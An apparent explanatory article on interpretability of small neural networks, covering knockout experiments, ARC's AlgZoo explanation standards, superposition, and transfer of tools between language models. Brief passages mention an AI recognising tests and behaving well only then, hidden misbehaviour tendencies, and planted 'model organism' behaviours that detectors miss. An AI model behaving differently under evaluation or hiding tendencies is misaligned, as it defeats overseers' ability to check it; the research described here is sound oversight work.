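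They then knocked out each neuron in turn by fixing its output at zero. A neuron's own term in the vulnerability formula predicted the resulting loss of test accuracy fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers and 0.72 for all 150 neurons together. This was the information-based measure that outperformed weight size in the comparison described earlier. The 150 neurons come from only ten networks, so they are weaker evidence than 150 separate cases would be.

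There is also a mathematical reason to expect the link. Later layers cannot recover information that only the removed neuron made available. If the surviving neurons leave 0.52 bits of uncertainty about ten equally likely digits, the network must misread at least 6% of the images, even if someone retrains all the later layers. But removing a neuron with zero vulnerability can still cause errors, because the later layers keep their old weights and may not use the information that remains in the other neurons. Unlike relay information, vulnerability does not take the network's answer into account, so it measures the information a layer makes available, not how the network uses it.

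In the most direct test, Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten new networks for each five-neuron layer. For every training image, they silenced one randomly chosen neuron in that layer only. The layer's average vulnerability fell roughly a hundredfold, while the intact network's accuracy stayed almost the same. Knocking out one of the layer's neurons lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in the standard networks.

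These networks were expected to survive a knockout because they had been trained with this kind of damage. Average redundancy, however, rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers. Training had protected the information without making much more of it available from single neurons, so the protection must have come partly from combinations of neurons that could substitute for one another. A search for individual neurons that duplicate each other would miss this kind of backup.

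Comparing neurons two at a time can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding redundancy. Suppose a layer has two groups of neurons, each storing a different feature of the digit, and several neurons in each group carry copies of that feature. The layer could lose any single neuron without harm, but most pairs drawn from different groups would show a lot of unique information, which could make each neuron look irreplaceable. Gutknecht and colleagues consider their results consistent with this kind of organisation, but the averages alone do not identify such groups.

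### An autoencoder with up to 2,048 units in a layer

To show that the averages work at a larger scale, Gutknecht and colleagues measured an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer called the bottleneck. It was trained on 100,000 small colour photographs of faces, and its largest layers had 2,048 units. This time Y was the image itself, so the averages describe how all of a layer's information about the image is distributed among its units.

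With a bottleneck of 128 units, the layers that rebuild the image were more redundant than the same-sized layers that encode it. Vulnerability was practically zero in every layer throughout training. Among bottlenecks of only 12 to 20 units, narrower ones had lower redundancy and higher vulnerability. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that narrow layers lack the room for backups that wide layers have.

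The finite set of images complicates this. The analysis treats the training images as the entire population, so the information can be calculated exactly instead of estimated. But 2,048 units with eight values each could hold 6,144 bits, while identifying one of 100,000 images takes only log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. The measurement therefore probably reaches its maximum, as in the experiments on compression, because nearly every image produces a different pattern. If that is still true with one unit missing, vulnerability would be zero whatever the network had learned.

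The 16.6-bit ceiling also affects redundancy. If the total stays at that ceiling, average redundancy is the sum of the information each unit carries on its own, divided by a constant. Two thousand units that each recorded an unrelated detail of the picture would score as highly redundant, because a few details are enough to identify one image among 100,000. The difference between the encoding and rebuilding layers may therefore mean only that single units carry more information in the rebuilding layers. Part of the effect of bottleneck width could also be arithmetic, because a wider bottleneck adds terms to the sum while the total can't exceed 16.6 bits.

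The digit classifier is a better test because its answer has only 3.32 bits and its layers have only five neurons each. The new averages avoid the rapid growth in the number of parts, so researchers can now calculate them for thousands of neurons. However, they still require as many images to distinguish real backups from chance patterns in the sample.

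## Attempts to explain a tiny network completely, 2026

Measures of shared information can show which neurons hold the answer, but not how the weights produce it. In January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote on their Transformer Circuits Thread that they knew of no account of how even a very simple network with a hidden layer classifies MNIST digits. A network without a hidden layer is fairly easy to analyze, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. But hidden-layer neurons seemed inscrutable, and the researchers eventually switched to language models.

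In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to predict the behaviour of neural networks from their weights, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, so even the largest has less than a tenth as many as the 784-20-10 digit classifier. ARC argued that researchers had put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The largest network that ARC itself had more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

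### Two tests of an explanation

To ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights rather than by testing it on examples. Such an estimate can be very crude, such as 10% for a network that chooses among ten positions, which requires no analysis. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

The first compares the estimate with random sampling at equal computing cost. If a network's true accuracy is p, running it on N random inputs gives an estimate with a mean squared error of

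p(1 − p) / N

For a network that is 95.3% accurate, sampling 10,000 runs typically estimates the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs. An explanation passes if its estimate has a mean squared error no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over networks trained from different random starts or over copies of one network with noise added to the weights, which takes less computation. ARC conjectures that some method of reasoning from the weights can always match sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network.

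The second test, surprise accounting, comes from an earlier ARC post, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation takes as given. Checking that a weight is positive adds 1 bit, because it could as easily have been negative. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits. The total also includes whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known.

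ARC calls a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is 10 bits of optimisation. An explanation that needs many more bits than training supplied presents facts as separate coincidences when they probably have a common cause.

### Networks that find the second-largest number

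ARC spent most of its time on networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. These are recurrent networks with d hidden neurons, which read n numbers one at a time:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

outputs = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the number read at step t, and hₜ is the list of hidden values before that step. W_hi contains the d weights from the input, W_hh the d² weights among the hidden neurons, and W_oh the nd weights to the outputs. The network has no biases, and its answer is the position with the largest output. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

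| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict at release | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 | fully understood | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not understood | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons |

### The 10-parameter network

The second largest of two numbers is the smaller one. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change what the network computes. ARC used this freedom to make the two input weights exactly +1 and −1, so we can call the neurons plus and minus.

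The hand-built version is easier to follow than the trained one. Each neuron has a weight of −1 to itself and +1 to the other. After both numbers have been entered, the plus neuron holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the minus neuron holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The output for the first position is the plus neuron's value minus the minus neuron's value, and the output for the second is the negative of that. If the numbers are 0.5 and 2, the plus neuron holds 1.5 and the minus neuron holds 0. The outputs are then 1.5 and −1.5, so the network correctly picks the first position.

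The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy sizes. When x₀ is positive, its neurons end up holding

plus = ReLU(x₁ − p x₀)

minus = ReLU(r x₀ − x₁)

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. If x₁ is greater than r x₀, only the plus neuron is on. If x₁ is less than p x₀, only the minus neuron is on. In between, both are. A negative x₀ gives three more regions of the same kind, so the plane of possible inputs has six regions, separated by straight lines through the origin. The network is linear within each.

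In the four regions where only one neuron is on, the network can't go wrong. The plus neuron raises the first output and lowers the second, and it is on alone only when x₁ is the larger number. The minus neuron does the opposite. Errors are possible only in the two regions where both neurons are on, which lie on either side of the origin along the line x₀ = x₁. There the second output exceeds the first by

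Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

For this to change sign exactly where the numbers are equal, a₀ and a₁ have to be equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network's boundary is therefore tilted away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region, and by 1/2,048 in the two together. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is this angle's share of the full circle:

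1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. Calculating it took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to produce more than a few errors.

For the second test, ARC counted 10 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and 4 for whether each weight between hidden neurons was larger or smaller than 1. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four safe regions added 4 bits, and their near-equality in the other two regions added 11 each, for a total of 40. The total could be slightly lower, because the comparisons in the safe regions follow from the size checks ARC had already counted.

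ARC did not measure the other number in this comparison, the bits of optimisation that went into the network. It judged only that 40 was plausible, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The number of bits used to store the weights is an upper limit, but at the usual 32 bits per weight that is 320. The second test therefore depends on a rough guess, although the first has a clear result here.

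### The 32-parameter network

Checking the regions one by one works for a list of two numbers, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For much longer lists, the checks would require more bits than storing the weights and more computation than sampling. ARC already considered this method inadequate for a list of three.

The 32-parameter network has approximate symmetries, which reduce both the computation needed and the surprise. ARC made two estimates, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, a much closer result than for the two-number network. ARC was also less certain that its understanding of this network was complete by the standard of the second test.

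### The running maximum in the 432-parameter network

With ten numbers, ARC gave up on listing regions and looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to form a small circuit that receives almost nothing from the other fourteen. At each step, to a good approximation,

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The sum of the two neurons, m, cannot be negative because neither neuron can be, so neuron 2 becomes m. Neuron 4 becomes x − m if the new number, x, is larger than m, and 0 otherwise. The new sum is therefore the larger of m and x, which is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number so far has been negative).

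| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat it.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same gap, except that neuron 6 leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. Such maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the maximum. ARC's hand-built network computes all ten such maxima, each leaving out a different position.

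The analysis stalled there. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not pair them with neurons in the hand-built network. It had also ignored the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons get more complicated. Most importantly, it had no estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling is hard to match here because one run takes only about 2,900 multiplications, and an ordinary computer can do 10,000 runs in well under a second. ARC issued a public challenge to match sampling and said that success on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

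### What readers have added

Two readers attempted the challenge in comments on the forum copy of *AlgZoo*. One found that the values reaching neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 from the previous step depend almost linearly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This relationship accounted for 99.2% of the variation, but closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader had not worked out how the weights produce the pattern, or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

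The other, Martin Keane, found that the network reaches 100% accuracy when every input except the two largest is set to zero. In Keane's account, the hidden values then move along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size separates the largest number's position from the second largest's. A commenter in the thread asked whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

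Keane next worked out which neurons are on at each moment. Once that is fixed, every step is linear, and multiplying the steps together gives a single matrix for each pair of positions. This is progress on the mechanism, and perhaps the clearest account so far of how this network stores a position. But the calculation takes only two numbers as input, and the network makes no mistakes with two numbers. Its 4.7% error rate comes from the other eight, so the calculation cannot yield the network's 95.3% accuracy.

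In a later comment on Paul Christiano's announcement *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reader reports having computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights and obtained 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure. According to the reader's summary, the network errs only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close to separate.

The perfect match is a reason for doubt. Even with a million runs, a sampled accuracy would typically be off by about 0.0002, so two independent figures would be very unlikely to agree to six decimal places. A match would be expected if both figures came from the same runs and the method had only sorted the observed errors by cause. The code is private, and the summary does not compare how much computation the method and sampling need or report an average over noisy copies of the network, so it does not establish that the method meets ARC's standard.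 Neither of the earlier attempts produced an estimate to compare.

Christiano's assessment in that discussion is harsher than ARC's table of results might suggest. He wrote that ARC could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that "explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for us". He was describing ARC's search for methods that scale up with more computing, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the verdict on the 10-parameter network, which was analyzed by hand.

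### Matching sampling on random networks

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports beating sampling on ordinary layered networks with wide layers and random weights. It lists very deep networks, narrow networks and trained networks as open problems. The 432-parameter network is both narrow and trained. According to the paper, a method for trained networks will probably need access to the course of training to find the structure that training produced.

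In the first phase of a public contest to test such methods, contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons on a fixed computing budget. Methods that used only formulas lost to careful sampling, according to *Predicting a network without running* (2026) by jamesrahenry, one of the 311 entrants. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value and found that even then it would have placed only about fifth. Measurements by jamesrahenry suggest that formulas do better as networks get wider and shallower. The second phase uses wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

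### Complete or partial explanation

The main advantage of ARC's strict standard is that it makes failure visible. It is easy to tell a convincing story about a few neurons, but a story that has to produce a number can be shown to be wrong. Looser tests accept more explanations. In Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a puzzle with small networks that find the largest number in a list, solvers have to reverse-engineer the algorithm. By that sort of test, the account of neurons 2 and 4 would be a success within its limited scope.

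Another test is to write weights by hand that match the trained network, as in *Challenge hand coding weights for efficient sequence*. This test can mislead. In AlgZoo, ARC's hand-built network for ten numbers is more accurate than the trained one, but most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it.

The second reason is that sampling is unlikely to find some failures. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, points out that some failures are too rare to appear in a practical number of runs, and that a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well in it. Sampling also shows how a network behaves only on the inputs tested. Christiano argues that if we know why a network is accurate on its training data, we can predict when it will stop being accurate on other data.

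For many purposes, however, a partial explanation is enough. Venkatesh and colleagues reduced the bias of small networks by weakening selected neurons, without fully explaining what those neurons computed. ARC likewise got the idea for a new network from five neurons in the original. The new network made about a fifth as many errors but used six more neurons. ARC also acknowledges that partial success could have practical benefits, particularly in estimating the probability of rare events. Christiano, who puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, says he understands why others choose more pragmatic work.

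A partial explanation gives no bounds on the behaviour of the part it leaves out. That part matters in the 432-parameter network, where Keane found that disabling almost any neuron reduced accuracy dramatically. Someone who wants to improve a network can ignore the unexplained neurons and measure the result, but ruling out a rare failure requires accounting for them too.

One difficulty in seeking a complete explanation is deciding what deserves the effort. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes the objection that a hidden tendency to misbehave may contribute nothing to performance in training, so a search for explanations of performance could miss it, while trying to explain everything would waste effort on details that don't matter. Another reader of Christiano's post objects that the weights determine what a network computes but not which parts of that computation matter to people.

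Christiano says an explanation should reduce the computing needed to answer specific questions. In his example, a good explanation of a chess program would make it possible to estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position with less computing than playing out many games. The estimate would fall in games where the program had stopped trying, even though the explanation would never include a statement that it had stopped. Such an explanation might be a huge mathematical object that no person could read. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as "interpretability".

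## What small networks have shown about larger ones

Even a complete explanation of a 432-parameter network would explain only that network. Its relevance to a network with billions of parameters depends on how researchers use it. They can use a small network to refute a universal claim, check a measurement method, suggest a mechanism to look for in larger networks, or estimate a general law.

### Four uses of a small network

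Claims about all networks are the easiest to refute with small ones, because a single counterexample of any size is enough. Saxe and colleagues refuted the 2015 claim that compression is necessary for generalisation in all networks by using ReLU and linear networks that generalised without compressing. But a counterexample doesn't show how larger networks usually behave, and it wouldn't refute a narrower claim about large networks.

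To check a measuring method, researchers need a network for which they already know the correct answer, such as the composite network that Hintze and Adami assembled from ten small ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms on a small network in which each input feature has its own known set of weights. Failing such a check is strong evidence against a method. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay in favour of tiny models, argues that it is hard to imagine why the problem would disappear in a larger network. Passing is weaker evidence that a method will work on larger networks, because they may store information differently, or the method may need more images or computing power than anyone has.

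A small network can show that a mechanism is possible and that ordinary training produces it. To find out whether a larger network has the same mechanism, researchers need to look for it there, preferably with an intervention, since different mechanisms can produce similar activity.

A general law describes how one quantity changes with another, such as error with the width of a layer. Establishing one requires measurements at several sizes and a reason to expect the trend to continue. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) gave a reason for their prediction about larger networks but did not measure information at larger sizes.

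### How much of its input each layer preserves

The layers of practical image networks are too wide for anyone to count their states. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) avoided this problem by asking only how much of a layer's own input one can reconstruct from its output.

They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs. In one typical layer, the filters read a patch of 3 × 3 positions with 128 values at each, or 1,152 numbers, and turn it into 128 outputs. At every layer, Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder, which rebuilds the patch from weighted sums of the outputs. They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Recoverability is

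R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average patch.

Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, recoverability fell from nearly perfect at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer. Each figure compares a layer with its own input, so 0.3 in the last layer doesn't mean 30% of the photograph is left.

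Depth predicted recoverability well in networks that repeat one type of layer, with a rank correlation of −0.97 in VGG16, but not significantly in ResNet50 or MobileNetV2, which alternate between types. How far a layer narrows its input was a more consistent predictor. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this using effective compression, their term for the number of independent directions that account for 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of outputs. Its rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 in the eight networks with enough layers to analyse. Four layers of ResNet50, all with 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs, show why the variation of the input matters.

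| Layer in the group | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

This link is partly arithmetic. A linear decoder that receives 128 values can only produce reconstructions that vary in 128 independent directions, so it cannot fully reconstruct patches that vary in 900.

To separate the effect of training from that of the layout, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced one layer's trained weights with random ones, gave the layer the same patches, and fitted a new decoder. They did this in the nine networks above and in four trained on the smaller CIFAR photographs. Average recoverability across layers was lower with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of the 13 networks. The differences were small, from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in one of the CIFAR networks, and four of them were smaller than about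 0.01, a difference that the choice of decoder could explain.

A small average difference can result from changes that offset each other. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave random weights only the directions that the trained filters respond to, recoverability rose in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying only how strongly the filters respond to each direction lowered it in all 13, and so did copying only how often each output is active. Training therefore changes what a layer passes on, but it does not generally make layers discard much more of their input than random weights would.

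High recoverability in a late layer can mean that earlier layers have simplified the input. In the last layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 when the network had learned to sort CIFAR images into 10 classes and 0.75 when it had learned to sort them into 100. Random weights gave practically the same average gap, so the gap comes from the layer's input. If the activity for ten classes varies in fewer directions, even a narrow layer can pass on nearly all of it. That would fit the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues saw in small networks, though Spiridonov and colleagues did not measure clusters.

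None of this tests whether training has the two phases described in 2017, fitting and then compression, because the networks had already finished training. Spiridonov and colleagues mention an earlier study that found both phases in VGG16, but the dispute over estimators applies to that result too.

### Recoverability is not mutual information

Recoverability has a practical advantage over mutual information, which is generally infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs. But the measured value depends on the decoder. In layers that actually narrow their input, larger decoders kept recovering more, so the figures are lower bounds on what can be recovered.

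Recoverability gives more weight to parts of the input that vary more. Suppose an input has two independent parts, one equal to 10 or −10 and the other to 1 or −1, with all values equally likely. A layer that passes on only one of the parts transmits 1 bit whichever part it is, but its recoverability is 100/101, or about 0.99, if it passes on the first part and about 0.01 if it passes on the second.

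Spiridonov and colleagues compared the two measures on problems small enough for an exact calculation. With 3 × 3 patches of black and white pixels and added noise, the rank correlation between recoverability and the information retained was 0.85 for a linear decoder and 0.97 for the best possible decoder. The linear decoder did worst on the comparison most relevant here, between a layer that had learned a task and a random one. It correctly identified the layer that retained more information in only 68% of those cases. The small differences between trained and random weights are therefore weak evidence about information in bits.

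### Storing more features than neurons

A layer's width limits how many independent directions it can pass on, but a network can partly get around this limit if few of the things it has to represent occur at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic showed this with small networks. They use "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person, and "superposition" for storing more features than there are neurons.

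Their basic network squeezes a list of feature strengths x into a smaller number of hidden neurons h and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ contains the same weights as W, used in the opposite direction, and b contains the biases. The experimenters generate the features, so they know exactly what the network has to store.

One hidden neuron is enough to show how this works, with a weight of +1 from the first feature, a weight of −1 from the second, and no bias.

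| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Hidden neuron | Rebuilt features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect when only one feature is present, because ReLU sets the other output, which would be negative, to zero. It fails when both are present, but if each feature independently occurs in 5% of inputs, both occur together in only 0.25%. A neuron reserved for the first feature would lose the second in 5% of inputs, twenty times as often.

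A trained network with two hidden neurons and five features to store kept only the two most important ones if all five were usually present. When features became rare, networks stored more of them than they had neurons. The least important features overlapped first, initially in opposite pairs like the one in the table. Networks could also compute with overlapping features. Calculating the absolute value of a feature normally takes two neurons, so 40 neurons should be enough for 20 features, but when features were rare enough, a 40-neuron network represented more than 40 features.

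Superposition may explain why many neurons in large networks respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over to large networks. They were much less sure about the geometric arrangements and how these developed during training.

### What language models confirmed and changed

The results from small networks suggested a way to look for superposition in large ones. If a layer stores many features as overlapping directions but only a few are active at a time, a second network might be able to separate them. For this, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a wide network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extracts interpretable features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the 2022 results with triggering these efforts.

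Finding such features in a large model supports the superposition account, but less strongly than the original experiments did, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the extracted ones against.

The arrangement of features did not carry over so well. In the 2022 account, overlap causes interference, so a network should keep features as far apart as it can. In language models, however, related features lie close together, and the months of the year form a circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, traced the mismatch to the artificial data, in which features mostly occurred independently. They trained the same kind of network on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. The rebuilt value of word i is

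x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the direction that stores word i and the sum is over all other words. The sum is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, giving them similar directions makes the presence of one help to rebuild the other.

In networks trained to rebuild lists of words, words with related meanings formed clusters when there were 200 hidden neurons. With 800, the clusters weakened, but a penalty on large weights brought them back. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. Keeping features apart and filtering out the interference takes a total squared weight of about one per feature. Using the correlations between features takes about one per hidden neuron, which is far less when features greatly outnumber neurons. The months also formed a circle. Correlations are therefore enough to produce such patterns,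 but language models do more than rebuild lists of words and could have them for additional reasons.

### A law for the effect of width

Language models' error falls predictably as the models grow, and superposition may partly explain why. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied the width m of the 2022 network and measured its reconstruction error. They controlled the amount of superposition with a term that either shrank the weights or pushed each feature's vector towards a length of 1.

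With little superposition, the error came from features the network had left out, so it depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the error falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the error by only 13%. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features and the error came from their overlap. This error fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, so doubling the width roughly halved it.

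Geometry explains the second result. When ν directions of length 1 share a space of m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two cannot be smaller than

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For 50,000 directions, this limit is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. When the directions greatly outnumber the dimensions, it is close to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models. These showed strong superposition, and their errors fell with width at close to the predicted rate. This supports a general law much better than a trend within small networks would, because the prediction held in models with a different design and task. The result doesn't establish the cause, since other theories also predict regular improvement with size. The law also depends on the network storing every feature, but *Emergent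 phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate state in which some features overlap while others are missing, even though all are equally important.

Superposition also makes it harder to explain a whole network. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly call interference in the weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining why a model gave one answer to reasoning about the model in general. Complete explanations like ARC's for AlgZoo networks would face the same obstacle in a model with many overlapping features.

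### Knockouts in a model with 56 billion parameters

Fakhar and Hilgetag developed their method of multiple knockouts on a game-playing network with 51 connections. Dixit and colleagues later applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model with 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers has eight sub-networks, called experts, and for each piece of text a routing network picks two of them. Dixit and colleagues calculated each of the 256 experts' Shapley values for arithmetic, recognising languages and naming capital cities. Sampling 1,000 orders for removing the experts took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

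One expert near the start of the model mattered for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in its layer made no significant difference. Experts in the first six layers contributed in similar ways to all tasks. In deeper layers, an expert that helped with one kind of arithmetic tended to help with the others, but helping with arithmetic did not predict whether it helped with languages or capitals.

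Dixit and colleagues ranked the experts by their contribution to plain arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on school math word problems, of which it normally solved about 65%. This was the best test of the ranking because the problems had not been used to calculate it.

| Experts removed | Effect on word problems |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | Slightly higher accuracy |
| The 70 lowest-ranked | Accuracy down by 14% |
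| One high-ranked expert | About as much damage as removing the 70 lowest-ranked |
| The 40 highest-ranked | No problems solved |

The ranking therefore predicts which experts the model can do without on a related task. The top 40 may not be specialists in mathematics, though, because experts that matter for every task also rank highly, and removing enough of those would ruin performance on any task.

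The method could be applied to a model as large as Mixtral because the researchers knocked out whole experts instead of single neurons. Each expert has roughly 200 million parameters, and Mixtral has 256 of them, not many more than the 200 neurons in the team's digit classifiers. Ranking Mixtral's neurons individually would take far more work.

### Reasons for caution

Some things happen only in networks above a certain size. Deep image networks appear to build up from edges to shapes to objects. The Transmitter's essay defends tiny models but cites this progression as something researchers cannot observe in the smallest ones. A digit classifier with one hidden layer has too few layers for it.

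It isn't obvious when two language models have the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond. They can perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit in the same position, connect to other parts of the model in the same way, or have a similar arrangement of weights. Only the first is strictly necessary, and a finding may carry over in one respect but not in another.

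Trott tested this on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a language model draws on. Some heads concentrate on the word (or part of a word) immediately before the current one. Trott measured the average share of attention each head gave to that position in four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with different random starts.

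The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head across the models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position varied much more than their timing: in the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 with some random starts and in layer 4 with others. A researcher who had studied one small Pythia model could therefore have predicted when the heads would appear in a larger one, but not reliably where. This was an easy case because the mechanism was simple and the models came from one family trained on the same text. Trott also measured only where the heads directed attention, and did not test whether the models' predictions depended on them.

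A known answer can also mislead if researchers put it into the network in an unrealistic way. Researchers often test interpretability methods on a "model organism", a language model deliberately trained to have an odd behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of these from two language models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each behaviour, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour displayed it about equally often.

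How easily the behaviour could be detected still varied greatly. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified it in 41% of tests on average. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by training fresh models on the answers of models that already had the behaviour, and for these the figure fell to 16%. Building the behaviour into an earlier stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, also tended to make it hard to find.

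Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training for only one of the behaviours. The rankings of the training methods often changed with the behaviour or the underlying model, so a good score on one model organism is poor evidence that a method would find a behaviour in another model. The same concern applies to the composite digit classifier, because the ordinary network lacked its tidy structure. Szablewski and colleagues add that models of this size are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviours, such as deception.

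### Carrying tools between language models

The strongest evidence that findings can carry over between model sizes comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They took tools built for one language model and used them in another, for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activity makes the model refuse harmless requests. The other tools recognised correct answers and positive reviews.

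Corresponding activity has different coordinates in different models, so a tool needs translating first. Armstrong and colleagues gave both models the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the activity of one to that of the other. They measured success by the share of the effect of the second model's own tool that the carried tool reproduced:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − baseline) / (effect of own tool − baseline)

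If a model's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80% and the carried one raises them to 40%, the recovery is 50%.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery for refusal |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| The same questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |

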